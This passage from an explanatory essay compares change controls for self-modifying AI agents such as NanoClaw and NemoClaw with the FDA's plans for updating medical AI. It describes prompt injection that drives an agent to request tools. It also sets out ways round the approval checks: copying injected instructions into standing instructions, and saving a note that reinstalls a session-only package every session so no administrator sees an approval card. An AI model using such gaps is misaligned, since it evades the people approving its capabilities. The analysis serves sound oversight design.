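The agent submits a request, and a human administrator receives a card with the details and the agent's stated reason. If the administrator approves, the host program outside the container makes the change, restarts the agent, and tells it to check that the change worked. An administrator who rejects a request can add a short reason, which the host passes on to the agent.

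The host also limits what an agent can request. One request can include at most 20 packages, and their names can't contain characters that might run as commands. Remote servers generally have to use an encrypted connection. According to the documentation, an agent influenced by *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in text it reads) would ask for this sort of new capability.

But an agent can edit its memory and standing instructions without asking anyone. These edits leave no approval record, and NanoClaw doesn't automatically keep earlier versions of the files. To undo an edit, the owner has to correct the file by hand or restore a backup.

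Other parts of NanoClaw are locked. The agent can't edit its container settings, the source code of the program that runs it, or its main instruction file, which the system rebuilds at every start. It can still change its instructions, though, by editing a separate file of standing instructions.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw appears to lock more when the agent starts. According to NVIDIA's promotional page *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026), the system fixes file restrictions when it creates the agent's isolated environment. The configuration directory is read-only, and the system checks it for tampering. Network access is blocked unless a rule allows it. NVIDIA says that even an agent under prompt injection can't relax these rules.

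NemoClaw's locks, as NVIDIA describes them, limit what an agent can reach. They don't control what it tries to do, and a coding agent inside them can still write and run new programs. NanoClaw's approval process is more flexible because a person can grant a new capability while the agent is in use, but that person can also be persuaded to grant a bad one.

### What makes these lists workable

The lists differ in who makes each change and what happens before it takes effect:

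| Change | Who makes it | Who approves it | Check before use | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibresolve version 2 | IMVARIA | The FDA, through the plan | Tests on 300 patients | Version 1 |
| A medical device's automatic update | The device's software | The FDA, through the plan | The tests in the plan | Depends on the plan |
| A new NanoClaw package or server | The host, at the agent's request | An administrator, each time | Checks on the form of the request | Remove it from the settings |
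| A NanoClaw memory or instruction | The agent | Nobody | None | Edit the file or restore a backup |

Fibresolve's list is practical because the program answers only one yes-or-no question, and doctors can usually establish the right answer later. Of the 300 patients in the test, 94.7% had undergone surgery that provided lung tissue for the diagnosis. IMVARIA and the FDA could therefore agree in advance on what number would be good enough. Even so, an automatic version would be difficult to test, because many new patients never have the surgery that would show whether its diagnosis was right.

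A general assistant has no comparable measure of success. When a NanoClaw agent requests a package, the administrator sees the package's name and the agent's reason, but no test results. The reason is also weak evidence against prompt injection, because hidden instructions that make the agent request a package could also make it write a convincing reason.

The approver's independence also matters. The FDA doesn't work for IMVARIA and can refuse a plan. But once it approves a plan, the manufacturer runs the tests itself and decides whether each update has passed. The company has good reason to be honest about the results because its product could be seized if it isn't. An agent may have no such reason, so NanoClaw enforces its limits with read-only files and a separate host program.

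Being able to undo a change limits the damage if everyone has misjudged it. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have a plan to restore an earlier version, "if applicable", but doesn't require one. In NanoClaw, an owner can list every approved change with one command and remove any that cause trouble. Removing a change may not restore the agent's old behaviour, however. If the agent used a faulty package for a month and saved its conclusions in memory, those conclusions will remain after the package is gone.

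### The same effect through different channels

NanoClaw sorts changes by *channel*, meaning the part of the agent that changes. It requires approval for new packages but not for notes, and forbids edits to the source code. These rules are easy to enforce because software can block writes to a file without analysing what the edit would do. But people usually care about how a change affects behaviour, and changes through different channels can have the same effect.

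Suppose engineers lock the code that makes the kitchen robot stop for toddlers. The robot could still save a note that small moving shapes on the floor are usually the cat, edit its standing instructions to say it should finish the washing-up without interruptions, or ask for a faster vision package that happens to miss small children. Each change could make the robot less likely to stop for a toddler, even though the stopping code stays the same.

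A single channel can also carry changes of very different importance. The note about the cat goes into the same memory as the note about the child's nut allergy. If every note needed approval, the family would soon stop reading the requests. But exempting all notes would mean treating memory as harmless, and Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it had a memory of its past work.

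NanoClaw's response to prompt injection has the same gap. The approval process makes it harder for a manipulated agent to get new tools, but the agent can copy the hidden instruction into its own standing instructions without approval. It may then follow that instruction in every later session with the tools it already has.

The FDA's plans classify changes partly by channel and partly by effect. A plan may permit retraining, but the retrained model must also pass its tests and keep its intended use. In the hypothetical patient alarm example, the manufacturer retrained the model as planned and found that it could now predict instability. The plan permitted the retraining, but the manufacturer needed a new submission to use the new ability.

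Sorting by effect is better in principle, but it only works for effects that somebody measures. An update that made Fibresolve slightly less accurate for one group of patients could still pass on its overall scores if nobody examined that group separately. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared results by age, sex and other characteristics, but many of these groups were small, and the researchers say their comparisons could reveal only gross inconsistencies.

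### Permitted changes that combine badly

Two changes can each be safe alone but dangerous together. Suppose the kitchen robot's arm moves at half a metre a second and its camera takes ten pictures a second, so the arm moves 5 cm between pictures. Engineers have found that the robot can avoid a child's hand as long as this distance is no more than 15 cm. They permit the robot to double its arm speed, which raises the distance to 10 cm. They also permit it to take half as many pictures to save power, which has the same effect. If the robot does both, the arm moves 20 cm between pictures, which is over the limit.

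Each optional change doubles the number of possible versions of the robot, so ten changes give 1,024 versions, including the original. Testing each change separately covers ten of the other 1,023, and testing all ten together covers one more.

The FDA's guidance handles interactions between changes better than a simple whitelist does. It recommends that manufacturers limit the number of changes, explain how each affects the others, and test the whole device after individual changes and after combinations of them. Manufacturers don't have to test every possible version as long as they test each one they release. Testing every released version becomes harder if a plan allows different updates at different hospitals, because 50 hospitals may then have 50 versions.

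NanoClaw's administrators consider requests one at a time. An agent that already has a tool for reading private email might ask for one that publishes web pages. The request looks harmless on its own, but with both tools the agent could publish somebody's private messages. The administrator can look up the agent's existing tools, but has to think to do so before approving the new one.

Changes that need no approval can also combine. A NanoClaw agent can install some packages without asking because they last only for the current session. It can also save permanent notes. If it writes a note telling itself to install the same package at the start of every session, it gets much of the benefit of a permanent installation without an administrator receiving an approval card.
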